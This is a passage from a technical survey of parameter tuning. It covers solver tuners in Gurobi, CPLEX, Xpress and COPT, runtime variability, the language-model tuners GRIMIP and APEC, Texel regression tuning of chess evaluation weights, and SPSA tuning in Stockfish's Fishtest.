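2. The tuner solves the model with the default configuration, or with one that the user supplies. This *baseline run* gives the time to beat.
3. It tries other configurations in a predefined order of priority. It leaves out parameters that are irrelevant to the type of model and any that the user has fixed.
4. For an integer program, it runs each configuration with several random seeds. It compares the mean runtimes or, if the user prefers, the longest ones.
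5. It discards a configuration before all the seeds have run if that configuration clearly cannot beat the best one so far.
6. It reports the best configuration with one changed parameter, the best with two, and so on. It omits any that changes more parameters without giving a better result.

If no run finishes within the time limit, the tuner can't usefully compare runtimes, so it uses a secondary criterion. By default it normally chooses the configuration with the smallest gap, but the user can ask for the best solution or the best bound instead. Once a configuration solves the model within the limit, the tuner goes back to comparing runtimes.

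Gurobi's *Parameter tuning tool*, an older introduction to the same program, includes an example with a small model called misc07. The tuner tested 12 configurations in 47.77 seconds and found that setting the parameter RINS to 0 reduced the runtime from 2.39 seconds to 1.72. This setting turns off a heuristic that looks for better solutions close to the best one found so far. It saves 0.67 seconds per run, so it would take 72 more runs to make up the time spent tuning.

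The current manual has a longer log for the same model, with three seeds per configuration and one parameter fixed by the user. The baseline runs took 0.97, 0.80 and 1.39 seconds, a total of 3.16. One candidate took 2.00 and 1.23 seconds with the first two seeds, which already totaled 3.23, so the tuner skipped the third. Adaptive capping in ParamILS uses the same reasoning. After 36 configurations, the tuner reported two improvements on the baseline's mean of 1.05 seconds. Setting RINS to 0 reduced the mean to 0.91 seconds, and also limiting cutting planes to one round reduced it to 0.76.

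The first of these improvements is doubtful because it depends on one slow baseline run of 1.39 seconds. Without that run, the baseline would average 0.89 seconds and beat the new setting. The second looks more reliable, since only one baseline run was faster than its slowest run, which took 0.83 seconds.

Using benchmark problems from energy planning, Miltenberger shows how much the gain from tuning depends on the models. On integer programs that all came from the same modelling software, the tuner reduced the mean runtime from 53.81 seconds to 7.3 and sped up every model. On randomly selected easy instances, the mean fell from 4.68 seconds to 3.24, but the speedup was not consistent. He measured both results on the same models he used for tuning.

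### Performance variability

A solver often has to choose between options that look equally good, such as two variables with the same branching score. The random seed or the order of the constraints in the file may decide which one it picks, and a different choice can lead to an entirely different search. Researchers call the resulting differences in runtime *performance variability*. Rounding errors can have the same effect by changing the outcome of close comparisons.

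A solver's running time on the same problem can vary enormously. Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, ran the solver SCIP 100 times on each of about 1,000 instances from MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of integer programs. They kept the default parameters and changed only the random seed and the order of constraints and variables. On one instance, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 were still running after four hours. Nobody had previously solved another of the instances to proven optimality, but two of the 100 runs did, one of them in 123 seconds. The paper also cites a well-known older case in which CPLEX solved the same model in 0.41 seconds on one operating system and 41.39 on another.

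Changing a parameter also disturbs these choices, so a setting can look like an improvement when it isn't one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) gives five runtimes for SCIP on an instance called neos18, with the constraints in a different order each time: 21.95, 26.94, 30.56, 56.14 and 99.54 seconds, a mean of 47. Suppose a tuner runs 12 settings once each, none of them really better than the default, and each run takes one of these five times at random. The probability that at least one setting takes 21.95 seconds is 1 − 0.8^12, or 93%. The tuner would then report a setting more than twice as fast as the default's mean.

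Running several seeds reduces the effect of randomness on tuning but does not remove it. Gurobi has seen subtle changes in the search alter runtimes by a factor of 100, and warns users that random effects will typically still heavily influence the tuner's final result.

Some instances need many more seeds than others. Adegbindin and colleagues combined the variation in runtime, final gap and search effort into a single score per instance. Most instances were fairly stable, but a minority varied widely. High scores were more common when the relaxation had many nearly equivalent solutions or when cost coefficients repeated, since both create ties. On 388 instances also run with Gurobi, the rank correlation between the two solvers' scores was only 0.40, so an instance that is stable in one solver may be erratic in another. The researchers could partly predict the scores from information available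 after presolve and the first relaxation, and they recommend spending extra runs on instances with high predicted variability before deciding whether an improvement is real.

Users can also exploit variability with a *bet-and-run* scheme, in which the solver starts several short runs with different seeds and continues only the most promising one. This can greatly speed up solving an instance whose solving time varies widely with the seed, without changing any parameters.

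### How other vendors deal with lucky settings

FICO's *Using the Tuner* describes a simpler search for its solver, Xpress. The tuner solves the problem with the baseline settings, then tries the entries in a list of parameters one at a time. FICO calls this list the tuner method and lets users write their own. It warns that a "lucky" setting may help by coincidence and will typically fail on similar problems, after a small change to the model, or with a new version of Xpress. To guard against this, the tuner can solve the problem several times with its rows and columns in random order. It can also test several settings in parallel, though this may slow down each run.

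As a similar safeguard, CPLEX can repeat the tuning on versions of the problem with reordered rows and columns. This is useful when the user tunes on only one problem, according to IBM's *tuning repeater*, a page on one of the tool's parameters. By default, the tool measures work in "ticks" instead of seconds, as IBM's *deterministic tuning time limit* explains, so the same search gives the same result each time, even if other programs are slowing down the computer. This removes timing noise, but not the effect of a lucky choice of branching variable.

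The CPLEX tool also does not change the optimality tolerances, according to AIMMS's *Tuning Tool*, a manual page for modelling software that uses CPLEX. Loosening them could gain speed by accepting worse solutions. COPT, a newer commercial solver, combines several of the same features. The *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022) lists reordered versions of the problem, a choice between the average and the maximum as the measure, and an automatic switch to the gap if the baseline run does not finish.

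### What vendors disclose about their defaults

Vendors say little about their defaults except that they put effort into choosing them and, in Gurobi's case, use thousands of models in testing. They do not explain how they find candidate values, which models they test on or how much a new set of defaults speeds up the same code.

Some defaults let the solver choose a method for each model, which makes it even harder for outsiders to see how much the vendors tune. Each automatic choice follows a rule in the closed code, probably with its own thresholds. A vendor could retune those thresholds for a new release without changing the published list of parameters and defaults.

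One of Miltenberger's tests suggests that replacing Gurobi's defaults with another fixed configuration saves little time on a varied set of models. He tuned Gurobi on a sample of linear programs, which have no whole-number variables, and reduced their mean runtime from 42.29 seconds to 22.73. When he applied the tuned configuration to the whole benchmark of 48 models, the mean fell only 12%, from 510.49 seconds to 447.24.

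### GRIMIP: a language model inside the search

Two systems from 2026 use language models to tune a solver separately for each instance. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRIMIP*, gave a language model the job that the random forest does in SMAC. For each instance, the system works as follows:

1. It runs Gurobi with default settings for 30 seconds and records features of the instance and of the run.
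2. The language model selects six of Gurobi's more than 200 parameters and proposes five configurations to start with.
3. In each later round, it proposes three configurations and predicts how well each will do and how uncertain the prediction is. The system calculates the expected improvement of each, runs the most promising one and adds the result to the model's information.

The search is short, averaging about 11 full evaluations per instance on one set of instances. The model's numerical predictions were poor, but it correctly ranked pairs of candidates for the same instance 70% of the time.

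The feedback from these runs matters. When Luo and colleagues asked language models for a single configuration without any trial runs, its performance was 2.0% worse than the default with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 3.6% worse with GPT-5.5 and 1.1% better with Claude Opus 4.7.

On hard instances, they measured the *primal-dual integral*, which adds up the gap over a run. It is low if the solver finds good solutions and bounds early. The table shows the reduction compared with Gurobi's defaults, and a negative figure means tuning increased the integral. SMAC tuned the solver separately for each instance and had as much time as GRIMIP.

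| Instance set | GRIMIP | SMAC | Gurobi's tuner | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item placement | 31.7% | 21.9% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Load balancing | 45.6% | 34.9% | −14.3% | −120.6% |
| Anonymous industrial problems | 25.4% | 23.3% | 0.8% | −8.7% |
| Ship routing | 42.3% | 28.3% | 1.9% | 25.8% |
| MIPLIB 2017 (a selection) | 12.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 9.9% |

GRIMIP had the best average on all five sets, but its lead on MIPLIB was small. Two other optimisers that do not use advice from a language model reached 12.1% there, and even random search came close. Choosing the right parameters for each instance was important to the method. On item placement, the full system reduced the integral from 195 to 133, but only to 149 when the six parameters were the same for every instance.

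On two sets of easier instances, none of the tuners improved on the default's mean runtime. Tuning also took many times longer than solving the instances, and Luo and colleagues point out that in practice nobody would tune separately for problems this simple.

### APEC: an agent that reads the solver's log

*Beyond the Black Box* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes APEC, an agent that looks at the COPT solver's log before changing its settings, as human experts usually do. After each run, a fixed program turns the log into a profile with 126 entries, such as the number of branches explored and the time per branch. The agent, which uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, forms a hypothesis about what is slowing the solver down. It then changes one or more settings and predicts how the next profile will differ.

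COPT's default settings failed to solve one instance within the 1,800-second limit. The agent switched to a different method for the relaxations and then made the cutting planes more aggressive, which reduced the runtime to 484.5 seconds. The cutting-plane setting controlled both the cuts made at the start of the search and those added later, so the agent tested the two separately. With only the later ones, COPT took 60.5 seconds. Lighter use of heuristics reduced this to about 36 seconds.

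For each instance, the tuners could use up to ten times the default run's time, including the time taken by the language model. On the 240 instances of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, APEC reached 1.58 times the default speed, compared with 1.16 for GRIMIP, 1.15 for SMAC and 1.06 for random search. These figures compare shifted geometric means, in which halving the runtime counts about equally on a slow instance and a moderately fast one. The ordinary mean runtime, with timeouts counted as 1,800 seconds, fell from 410 seconds to 333, a ratio of 1.23. On the five other sets, APEC's speedups ranged from 1.01 to 1.96.

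The comparison with SMAC is uneven because SMAC could change only six parameters, while APEC could change 42. GRIMIP chose from the same 42 but searched only six per instance. Part of APEC's lead may therefore come from its larger search space. Luo and colleagues also tested simpler versions of APEC on 187 of the easier MIPLIB instances, where the full system reached 1.80 and an agent with only the raw logs reached 1.62. They did not test a version without logs, so it is unclear how much reading the logs contributed.

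Performance variability also affects these results. Each configuration ran only once per instance, and nobody reran the selected configurations to confirm the gain. If the default had solved the instance, the tuners accepted any configuration at least 2% faster. Choosing the fastest of several single runs overstates the speedup, as in the neos18 example. The same selection rule applied to all the tuners, so the size of the speedups is more doubtful than APEC's lead.

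The agent marked 750 of its predictions as confirmed and 1,582 as refuted. Experts checked its explanations for a sample of 60 of these verdicts against the logs, and judged 45 supported, nine contradicted and six without enough evidence. In one contradicted case, the agent attributed a faster run to less time per branch, but the time per branch had more than doubled, and the run was faster because the solver explored fewer branches.

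Tuning for one instance saves time overall only if later runs make up for the time the search took. At 1.58 times the default speed, each later run saves about 37% of the default runtime, so a search that uses its full budget of ten default runs needs 28 later runs to break even. Few people solve exactly the same instance 28 times, so the settings would also have to work on similar instances, which Luo and colleagues did not test.

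The calculation is different when the default cannot solve an instance within the time limit. This happened on 211 instances across all six sets, and APEC solved 25 of them. But the budget for each instance was ten times 1,800 seconds, or five hours, and the default might have solved some of them given that long.

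## Tuning a chess evaluation by regression on game results

ParamILS and SMAC can test a configuration only by running the target solver with it. Chess programmers can tune one part of an engine, the evaluation function, with less computation. A good evaluation of a position should predict who goes on to win, so a programmer can take millions of positions from finished games and look for the parameter values that best predict the results, without playing any new games.

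The method suits handwritten evaluations because they are mostly weighted sums. The engine counts features of a position, such as extra pawns or rooks on open files, multiplies each count by a *weight* and adds up the products. The total is usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In this section, a positive score favours White.

### From Othello to chess

Some early tuning methods adjusted the weights until a program chose the same moves as experts. Michael Buro, in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995), fitted them to game results instead. For his Othello program Logistello he used *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome with two possibilities. If x1 to xn are the features of a position and β1 to βn their weights, the estimated probability that the player to move will win is

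P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β1·x1 + … + βn·xn))).

The formula converts the weighted sum, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A given score then means the same thing in the opening as near the end of the game, so the program can compare positions from different phases.

Buro took his data from about 60,000 games that early versions of Logistello and another program had played over two years. He avoided relying on expert games because strong players all secure the important features, which then vary too little for a regression to measure their value. His games started from mostly unbalanced openings, and some contained bad mistakes, such as losing a corner. Without those mistakes, the regression could not have estimated how much a corner is worth. He counted draws as half a win and fitted separate weights for different stages of the game.

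In 200-game matches, the version with logistic regression scored 61.8% against one that used a quadratic formula and 55.3% against one that used an older linear method. Only the first result was statistically significant. The quadratic version needed about 50% more thinking time to play equally well.

The Chess Programming Wiki traces the use of logistic regression in chess to Arkadiusz Paterek's engine Gosu in 2004. In *Insanity... or Tal style?* (2009), Miguel Ballicora described a similar experiment with his engine Gaviota. He fitted its weights to the results of games between computers, using about 6 million fairly quiet positions. After some 2,000 fast test games, the new version appeared to be about 80 Elo stronger. Ballicora thought this mainly showed how bad his old weights had been.

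He had previously tried to copy the scores of two stronger engines, without success. In some positions one engine gave +7 pawns and the other +3, which counts as a large error in a regression on raw scores. Ballicora argued that predicting the probability of winning reduces this problem. On a typical scale, going from +3 to +7 raises the expected score from about 85% to 98%, while going from −2 to +2, also four pawns, raises it from about 24% to 76%.

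Ballicora's post attracted little interest. In January 2014, Tom Likens started a forum discussion, *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*, and Peter Österlund replied with a full account of how he tuned his engine Texel. That account made the technique popular, and chess programmers now call it Texel tuning.

### Texel's method step by step

The procedure that Österlund describes in *Texel's Tuning Method* is as follows:

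1. Take 64,000 games between recent versions of the engine at a fast time control, such as 1 second plus 0.08 seconds per move. Österlund already had these games from testing earlier changes.
2. Extract all positions except those from the opening book and those where the engine had already found a forced mate. This leaves about 8.8 million.
3. Run a *quiescence search* on each position. This short search plays out pending captures before it scores the position. If White's queen has just taken a defended knight, a simple count puts White a knight ahead, but the quiescence search sees that Black can take the queen.
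4. Convert each score s into a predicted result between 0 and 1 with the *sigmoid* function below.
5. Calculate the mean squared error E between the predictions and the actual results.
6. Adjust the weights to make E as small as possible.

The two formulas are

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−K·s/400))

E = (1/N) · Σ (R_i − σ(q_i))²,

where N is the number of positions, q_i is the quiescence score of position i, and R_i is the result of its game: 1 for a white win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a black win. K is a scaling constant. Österlund chose the K that gave the smallest error with his existing weights, which was 1.13, and never changed it. The predictions depend only on K times the score, so doubling K and halving every weight would change nothing.

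Take a position with a score of +100 centipawns, and let K = 1. The prediction is

σ(100) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64.

If the game ended in a draw, the position contributes (0.5 − 0.64)² ≈ 0.02 to the sum. A white win contributes 0.13 and a black win 0.41.

Suppose the training set contains many positions that are equal except that White has both bishops and Black does not, and that White scored 57% in those games. The error on these positions is smallest when σ(s) = 0.57, a score of about 49 centipawns, so the regression would set the bishop-pair bonus to that value. In real positions many features occur together, and the regression finds the combination of weights that best fits all the results.

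For step 6, Österlund used a simple local search. It increases one weight by 1 and recalculates E. If E falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries reducing the weight by 1 instead. It then moves on to the next weight, and it stops when a full pass through all the weights brings no improvement. Österlund thought the choice of search method mattered little. Later programmers often used faster methods that calculate the slope of E with respect to all the weights at once.

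### Why it can tune hundreds of weights but no search parameters

Texel had about 400 weights, and a full tuning run usually took under six hours on a 16-core computer. Measuring the effect of a small change in each weight took about 25 minutes in total, or roughly four seconds per weight. Testing one such change through play could take tens of thousands of games. Österlund guessed that CLOP, a tuner that plays games, would need at least ten years to tune 400 parameters reliably.

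The regression takes so much less computation because it can reuse the same 8.8 million positions for every weight. A single position may contain information about pawn structure, king safety and rook placement. Comparisons between two sets of weights are also free of random noise, because both use the same positions and recorded results. The weights can still overfit the games. Positions from the same game share one result, so the data contain only 64,000 independent outcomes, but Österlund considered this more than enough for 400 weights.

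Regression on game results does not work for search parameters such as the margin for futility pruning. A narrower margin saves time, but this only helps when the engine plays against the clock, and E does not account for time. The recorded games all used the old margin, so their results do not show how the engine would have performed with a new one. Thomas Petzke, who wrote the engine iCE, said in the same discussion that he could not imagine tuning such parameters without playing games. Programmers tune them with SPSA and similar methods.

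### How much engines gained

Österlund measured each improvement to Texel with 32,000 games:

| Change | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| Tuning most of the evaluation weights | 24.6 |
| Making more weights available for tuning, in three stages | 4.0 + 5.8 + 2.8 |
| Using positions from more recent games | 12.8 |
| Keeping positions he had previously filtered out | 39.4 |
| Separate queen tables for the middlegame and endgame | 10.2 |
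| Total | 99.6 |

If half the games were draws, two standard errors are about 2.7 Elo, so only the gain of 2.8 could easily be due to chance. The gain of 10.2 came partly from a change to the program. Österlund first had to let a queen have different values on the same square in the middlegame and the endgame, and the regression then set those values.

Other developers reported large gains when they first tuned a handwritten evaluation. In *Impressive Texel-tuning results* (2017), Sander Maassen vd Brink reported that tuning reduced the error of his engine chess22k from 0.0654 to 0.0586. Among other changes, tuning raised the value of a rook from 500 to 645 centipawns and that of a queen from 950 to 1,200. In a tournament with 500 games per engine, the tuned version finished 170 Elo above an otherwise identical version with the old values. Each rating had an error margin of about 27 Elo.

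Jonathan Kreuzer had already spent a lot of time tuning his engine by hand when he tried regression. In *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic*, he estimates that automatically tuned values added almost 200 Elo between versions 1.8 and 2.2. The total gain was over 300 Elo, and he attributes the rest to search improvements. He also added new evaluation terms in this period, so the 200 Elo probably includes some of their effect. The figures come from games between versions of the same engine, and he expects a smaller gain on public rating lists.

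Engines with well-tuned weights have less to gain from further tuning. *Evaluation & Tuning in Chess Engines* (2020) describes Andrew Grant's work on his engine Ethereal. He had been tuning its simpler terms for some time before he worked out the mathematics for terms that are not plain weighted sums, such as king safety. Three rounds of tuning with the improved method gained about 10, 3.4 and 2.3 Elo. Grant later gained about 7 more by adding some 10 million new positions. The engine Weiss gained 50 Elo with his method and data, although Grant believed that its developer had already been tuning it with an older set of his positions.

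Österlund could not tell whether Texel improved so much because the method was good or because the old weights were bad. The same doubt applies to SPEAR's 500-fold speedup on software verification.

### Features that go along with winning

Österlund's biggest concern was that the regression rewards features that correlate with wins, even if they don't cause them. For instance, Texel's tuned evaluation had a penalty of 128 centipawns for a white queen on b7 in the middlegame. He suspected that a queen usually gets there early in the game by taking a "poisoned" pawn, after which the opponent wins a pawn back. The penalty is right on average, but it is inaccurate when the queen is on b7 for some other reason.

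Kreuzer's evaluation began to favour knights on the edge of the board, which is usually a poor place for them. He thinks this was because the engines in his games mostly put a knight there only when it was useful, for example in an attack on the king. The data therefore contained few examples of badly placed knights. Buro had included games with blunders to avoid this problem. More training games reduced the effect in Slow Chess but did not remove it.

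Game results can also mislead when an engine cannot convert a winning position. A king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king, but the technique is difficult. If an engine cannot carry it out, all its games with this ending are drawn, and the regression will score such positions as equal. Österlund pointed out that the method works better for advantages that an engine can exploit without specific knowledge of them. An engine with no bonus for the bishop pair may still win more often with two bishops because its evaluation rewards mobility, and the regression can then find the bonus.

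Stopping games early can do even more damage. In *Experiments in generating Texel Tuning data*, Pawel Osikowski lost more than 100 Elo by tuning on games that were often adjudicated well before any pawn became a queen. Some of the tuned values were very strange, and those for endgame pawns gave no reward for reaching the last ranks.

### Which positions to train on

The largest gain in the Texel table, 39.4 Elo, came from adding positions to the training set where the quiescence score differed greatly from the score of the full search during the game. Österlund had previously removed these positions because he thought they would only add noise, but an engine has to evaluate positions like these all the time.

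*Choosing positions for Texel's Tuning Method* (Zurichess, 2016) reports an experiment on this question. The developer of the engine Zurichess generated 350,000 very fast games, extracted about 10 million positions and selected 2 million at random for each tuning run. For each position, Zurichess looked one move ahead and then ran a quiescence search, and the regression used the position at the end of the expected line. The tuned engine then played between 900 and 47,700 games against a fixed version. The table shows the difference in Elo for each of three runs per rule.

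| Selection rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep duplicates and captures | +10 ± 7 | −4 ± 5 | 0 ± 3 |
| Keep duplicates, drop captures and the positions just before them | −23 ± 13 | −36 ± 15 | −49 ± 19 |
| Drop duplicates, keep captures | +8 ± 6 | +3 ± 4 | +2 ± 3 |
| Same, but also drop drawn games | 0 ± 3 | −2 ± 4 | −4 ± 5 |
| Drop duplicates and endgames with at most four pieces besides pawns | +10 ± 6 | +7 ± 6 | +6 ± 5 |

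Only the harm from dropping captures is clear. The rule removed the five positions up to and including each capture, so it left out whole phases of the game in which pieces were being captured. It also distorted the weights, making the queen's middlegame value 3.3 times its endgame value, compared with 1.9 times under the first rule. The other differences are small relative to the error margins, and the same rule could gain 10 Elo in one run and lose 4 in another. The matches also stopped early when a result looked decisive, which tends to exaggerate measured differences.

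A training set of quiet positions can work well if it covers the whole game. Maassen vd Brink used a ready-made set from the developer of Zurichess and scored the positions directly, which was much faster than running a quiescence search on each. Grant chose ten random positions from each game, searched each to a depth of 12, played out the expected moves and stored the final position, where most pending captures had been resolved.

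### Better prediction and weaker play

A lower error does not guarantee a stronger engine. In *cursed parameters in Texel tuning* (2017), Pawel Koziol describes changing the weights of his engine Rodent by hand and checking each change against one or two million positions. He found several "cursed" parameters for which values that lowered the error made the engine play worse. Other features, such as the queen threatening to give check, had always helped in games but did not affect the error. Koziol suspected that these features occur too often on the losing side.

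His evidence is limited because he tested the changes with only 1,000 to 4,000 games. If half were draws, two standard errors are about 16 Elo for 1,000 games and 8 for 4,000, so some of the curses may have been bad luck. Jon Dart, the developer of the engine Arasan, made this point in his reply, but he also agreed that prediction and playing strength are imperfectly related. The move that decides a game may come long after the position in the training set, which adds noise that affects rare features most. Dart recommended *regularisation*, which adds to the error a penalty for large weights, and thought there was no real substitute for testing the result in games.

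During a search, an engine also scores millions of positions that arise from bad moves and will never occur in a game. The weights have to rank these positions correctly so that the engine rejects the bad moves, but the training set contains only positions that players reached.

### From hundreds of weights to millions

A weighted sum followed by a sigmoid is the simplest possible neural network, with a single artificial neuron. Larger networks put more layers of neurons between the position and the score, but programmers fit them in much the same way. *TL;DR*, a forum post about training chess networks, gives the usual error for one position as

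(σ(output) − target)².

The target is often a mixture of the game's result and the score from a search. According to Dart, in *NNUE — Newbie Questions* (2022), a setting called lambda determines the weight of the search score, from 0 (only game results) to 1 (only search scores). Dart used 0.75 for Arasan. If a search gives +100 centipawns, which converts to an expected game score of 0.64, and the game is drawn, the target is 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61. He believed that Stockfish used 1 at the time, in which case its network learned to predict the score of a deeper search.

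According to Chess Programming Wiki, the network in Stockfish 14 has 45,056 inputs per side, each connected to 520 outputs in the first layer. That layer alone therefore has about 23.4 million weights, nearly 60,000 times as many as Texel had. Gary Linscott, in *Pytorch NNUE training* (2020), describes experiments for Stockfish with 2 billion training positions.

The old problems remained at this scale. Stockfish's best network had a higher error than weaker ones under one version of the error that Linscott's group used. Training from scratch on data from searches to depth 20 gave a far weaker network than data from depth 5, although deeper searches give more accurate scores. Linscott attributed this to the deeper scores being too hard for the network to learn. Stockfish's training software therefore includes a script that plays candidate networks against each other and ranks them by the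 results.

People still choose the training positions, the target, the error formula and what the inputs represent. In Stockfish 14, each input stands for a combination of the king's square, a type of piece and that piece's square. Programmers also fix the sizes of the layers in the code, and a later version of Stockfish sets them to 3,072, 15 and 32. Programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, developed this kind of network so that an ordinary processor could update it quickly after each move, and Stockfish adopted it.

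In a handwritten evaluation, a person proposes a term, such as a bonus for the bishop pair, and the regression finds its value. Tuning can also help to select terms. Kreuzer would add a new term with a weight of zero, run the tuner and keep the term only if the error fell noticeably. A neural evaluation has no handwritten term for the bishop pair. If the network scores two bishops higher than a bishop and a knight, the difference comes entirely from the fitted weights.

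This makes it hard to separate tuning from structural change. Retraining a network with the same layers only changes the values of existing parameters, so by the usual definition it is tuning, even if the new values contain chess knowledge that programmers once had to write as code. Replacing a handwritten evaluation with a network is a structural change, but the network is useless until a program has fitted its millions of weights. The gain depends on both the design and the fitting, so neither invention nor tuning accounts for all of it.

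## Tuning chess engines by playing games: SPSA and its rivals

Regression on recorded games cannot tune search parameters such as the futility pruning margin, because their effect on playing strength depends on thinking time. Coulom argues in *CLOP* that a reliable and general tuning method has to measure strength by game results.

### How many games a 2 Elo difference takes

A 2 Elo lead is worth 0.00288 points per game, and a single result has a standard deviation of about 0.354 points if half of the games are draws. The figure of 60,000 games given earlier is the number n at which the lead equals two standard errors:

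n = (2 × 0.354 / 0.00288)² ≈ 60,000.

Testers can reduce this number by having the two versions play each opening twice with colours reversed, so an opening that favours White helps each version once. Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, reproduces the developers' notes on each change. One test in its *Dev Builds » 20231210-2223* (2023) took 32,060 games and had an error margin of 1.8 Elo. At that rate, about 26,000 games would give a margin of 2 Elo. Even then, if the true improvement were exactly 2 Elo, the measured gain would be smaller than the margin half of the time.

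Comparing five values for each of ten parameters with this precision would take 1.3 million games.

### How SPSA estimates every slope from one result

*Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA) is a form of hill climbing. It estimates how strength changes with each parameter (the *slope*) and takes a small step in the direction of improvement. An older method estimates each slope separately and needs two measurements per parameter. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) explains how SPSA needs only two measurements in total, however many parameters there are. In chess, a match between two versions of the engine replaces both measurements.

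Let θ be the current configuration and k the number of iterations so far. One iteration works as follows:

1. For each parameter i, the tuner picks a sign Δ_i at random, either +1 or −1.
2. It creates two versions of the engine, one with every parameter at θ_i + c_k·Δ_i and the other with every parameter at θ_i − c_k·Δ_i.
3. The versions play a pair of games. Let m be the first version's wins minus its losses, a number from −2 to 2.
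4. The tuner updates every parameter:

θ_i ← θ_i + a_k · m / (c_k · Δ_i).

Each parameter moves slightly towards its value in the winning version. Here c_k controls how far apart the two versions are, and a_k controls how far the parameters move after a result.

A single result cannot show which parameter was responsible for a win, but the random signs separate their effects over many iterations. Suppose that raising x makes the first version 2 Elo stronger than the second, and raising y makes it 1 Elo stronger. There are four equally likely combinations of signs:

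| Sign of x | Sign of y | First version's lead in Elo | Lead × sign of x | Lead × sign of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| + | − | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| − | + | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| − | − | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The averages in the last two columns are the separate effects of x and y. With 100 parameters, the effects of the other 99 cancel out in the same way.

Spall gives an example from outside chess, a simulated wastewater plant whose controller was a neural network with 412 weights. After 80 iterations, SPSA and the one-at-a-time method had reached similar accuracy, but SPSA had used 160 measurements and the other method 65,920.

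### Gain sequences and a worked iteration

The two step sizes shrink during the run according to the *gain sequences*

a_k = a / (A + k + 1)^α

c_k = c / (k + 1)^γ.

Large steps help at the start, when the parameters may be far from their best values, and small steps reduce random movement at the end. The constant A keeps the first few updates from being too large. Spall recommends α = 0.602 and γ = 0.101, which are the lowest exponents that theoretically guarantee convergence, according to Chess Programming Wiki (2018). In a run of 50,000 game pairs with A = 5,000, c_k falls to about a third of its initial value and a_k to slightly less than a quarter. For extremely long runs, the documentation of PennyLane, a software library for quantum computing, gives α = 1 and γ = 1/6 as the best exponents, which make the steps shrink faster.

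Joona Kiiski, a Stockfish developer, simplified the choice of a_k in his program *SPSA Tuner for Stockfish Chess Engine*. He defined a relative step size R_k = a_k / c_k², so that the update becomes

θ_i ← θ_i + R_k · c_k · m · Δ_i.

Take a futility margin of 100 with c_k = 10, a second constant of 40 with c_k = 4, and R_k = 0.002 for both. Suppose the random signs are + for the margin and − for the other constant. The first version then plays with 110 and 36, and the second with 90 and 44. If the first version wins one game and draws the other, m is 1 and the new values are

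100 + 0.002 × 10 × 1 × (+1) = 100.02

40 + 0.002 × 4 × 1 × (−1) = 39.992.

If the first version had lost one game and drawn the other, the values would have moved to 99.98 and 40.008. A single game has little effect, since moving the margin by 10 at this rate takes 500 more wins than losses.

### Kiiski's method and the choice of step sizes

*Universal Parameter Optimisation in Games Based on SPSA* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) proposed SPSA for game programs. Kiiski later came up with a very similar method for Stockfish. In *Stockfish's Tuning Method* (2011), he called it "not mathematically very sound" and suspected that someone had invented it before. He credited it with making Stockfish 40 to 70 Elo stronger. Each run tuned 7 to 35 variables over 30,000 to 100,000 very fast games.

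Kiiski's version differed from Spall's in two ways. It drew the size of each change from a bell curve instead of using a fixed size with a random sign, and its steps did not shrink. He found that the important variables moved towards their best values while the others took a "random walk". The engine got stronger at first, then weaker as the random movement outweighed the gains, so he had to stop each run at a suitable moment.

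A rough calculation shows why. Over 50,000 games with constant step sizes and R = 0.002, the better of two parameter values that differ by 2 Elo wins about 288 more games than it loses, which moves the parameter by 0.58 times c. Chance alone typically produces a surplus of about 108 wins or losses (one standard deviation, assuming results vary as much as in the December 2023 test), which moves the parameter by 0.22 times c. If the two values differ by only 0.2 Elo, the expected movement is 0.06 times c, so chance mostly determines where the parameter ends up.

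Kiiski therefore advised choosing changes large enough to make a difference of at least 1 to 3 Elo. With very large changes, however, raising and lowering a value may no longer have symmetrical effects.

He also warned against tuning every entry in a table separately, since each has too little effect. Stockfish's developers instead adjusted a whole table with two variables, one that added the same amount to every entry and one that scaled them all. Marco Costalba, another Stockfish developer, compared these variables to the brightness and contrast controls on an old television. He wrote in the forum thread *Stockfish's tuning method*, where Kiiski had posted his text as zamar, that using them was what made the tuning work.

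In the same thread, Coulom pointed out the similarity to SPSA and explained that the steps must shrink to guarantee convergence. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, objected to self-play. He argued that an engine tuned against itself learns to exploit its own weaknesses, which other opponents may not share. He preferred to test against several engines.

Stockfish's developers later built SPSA into Fishtest, the system that distributes their test games to volunteers' computers. When they released Stockfish 16, they reported that Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores. Developers mark the constants they want to tune in the code, then enter a range and the final values of c and R for each one. Fishtest calculates the rest of the gain sequences from these.

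Choosing c still requires trial and error. Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, recommends a higher c if the values hardly move and a lower one if they move at random. If the values have barely changed after a few thousand games, the run is useless and the developer should stop it. For evaluation parameters, Kiiski had success with a final R of 0.002 and a final c of 4 centipawns. Less sensitive parameters need a larger c.

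Differences in computer speed add more noise. Fishtest can reduce this noise by limiting the number of positions each engine searches instead of its time, but this suits only changes that hardly affect the engine's speed.

### A tune is only a proposal

Every game in an SPSA run is between two altered versions of the engine. The run never tests an engine with the final values against one with the old values, so it does not show whether the engine has improved. Developers check this with a separate *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which stops once the evidence is strong enough.

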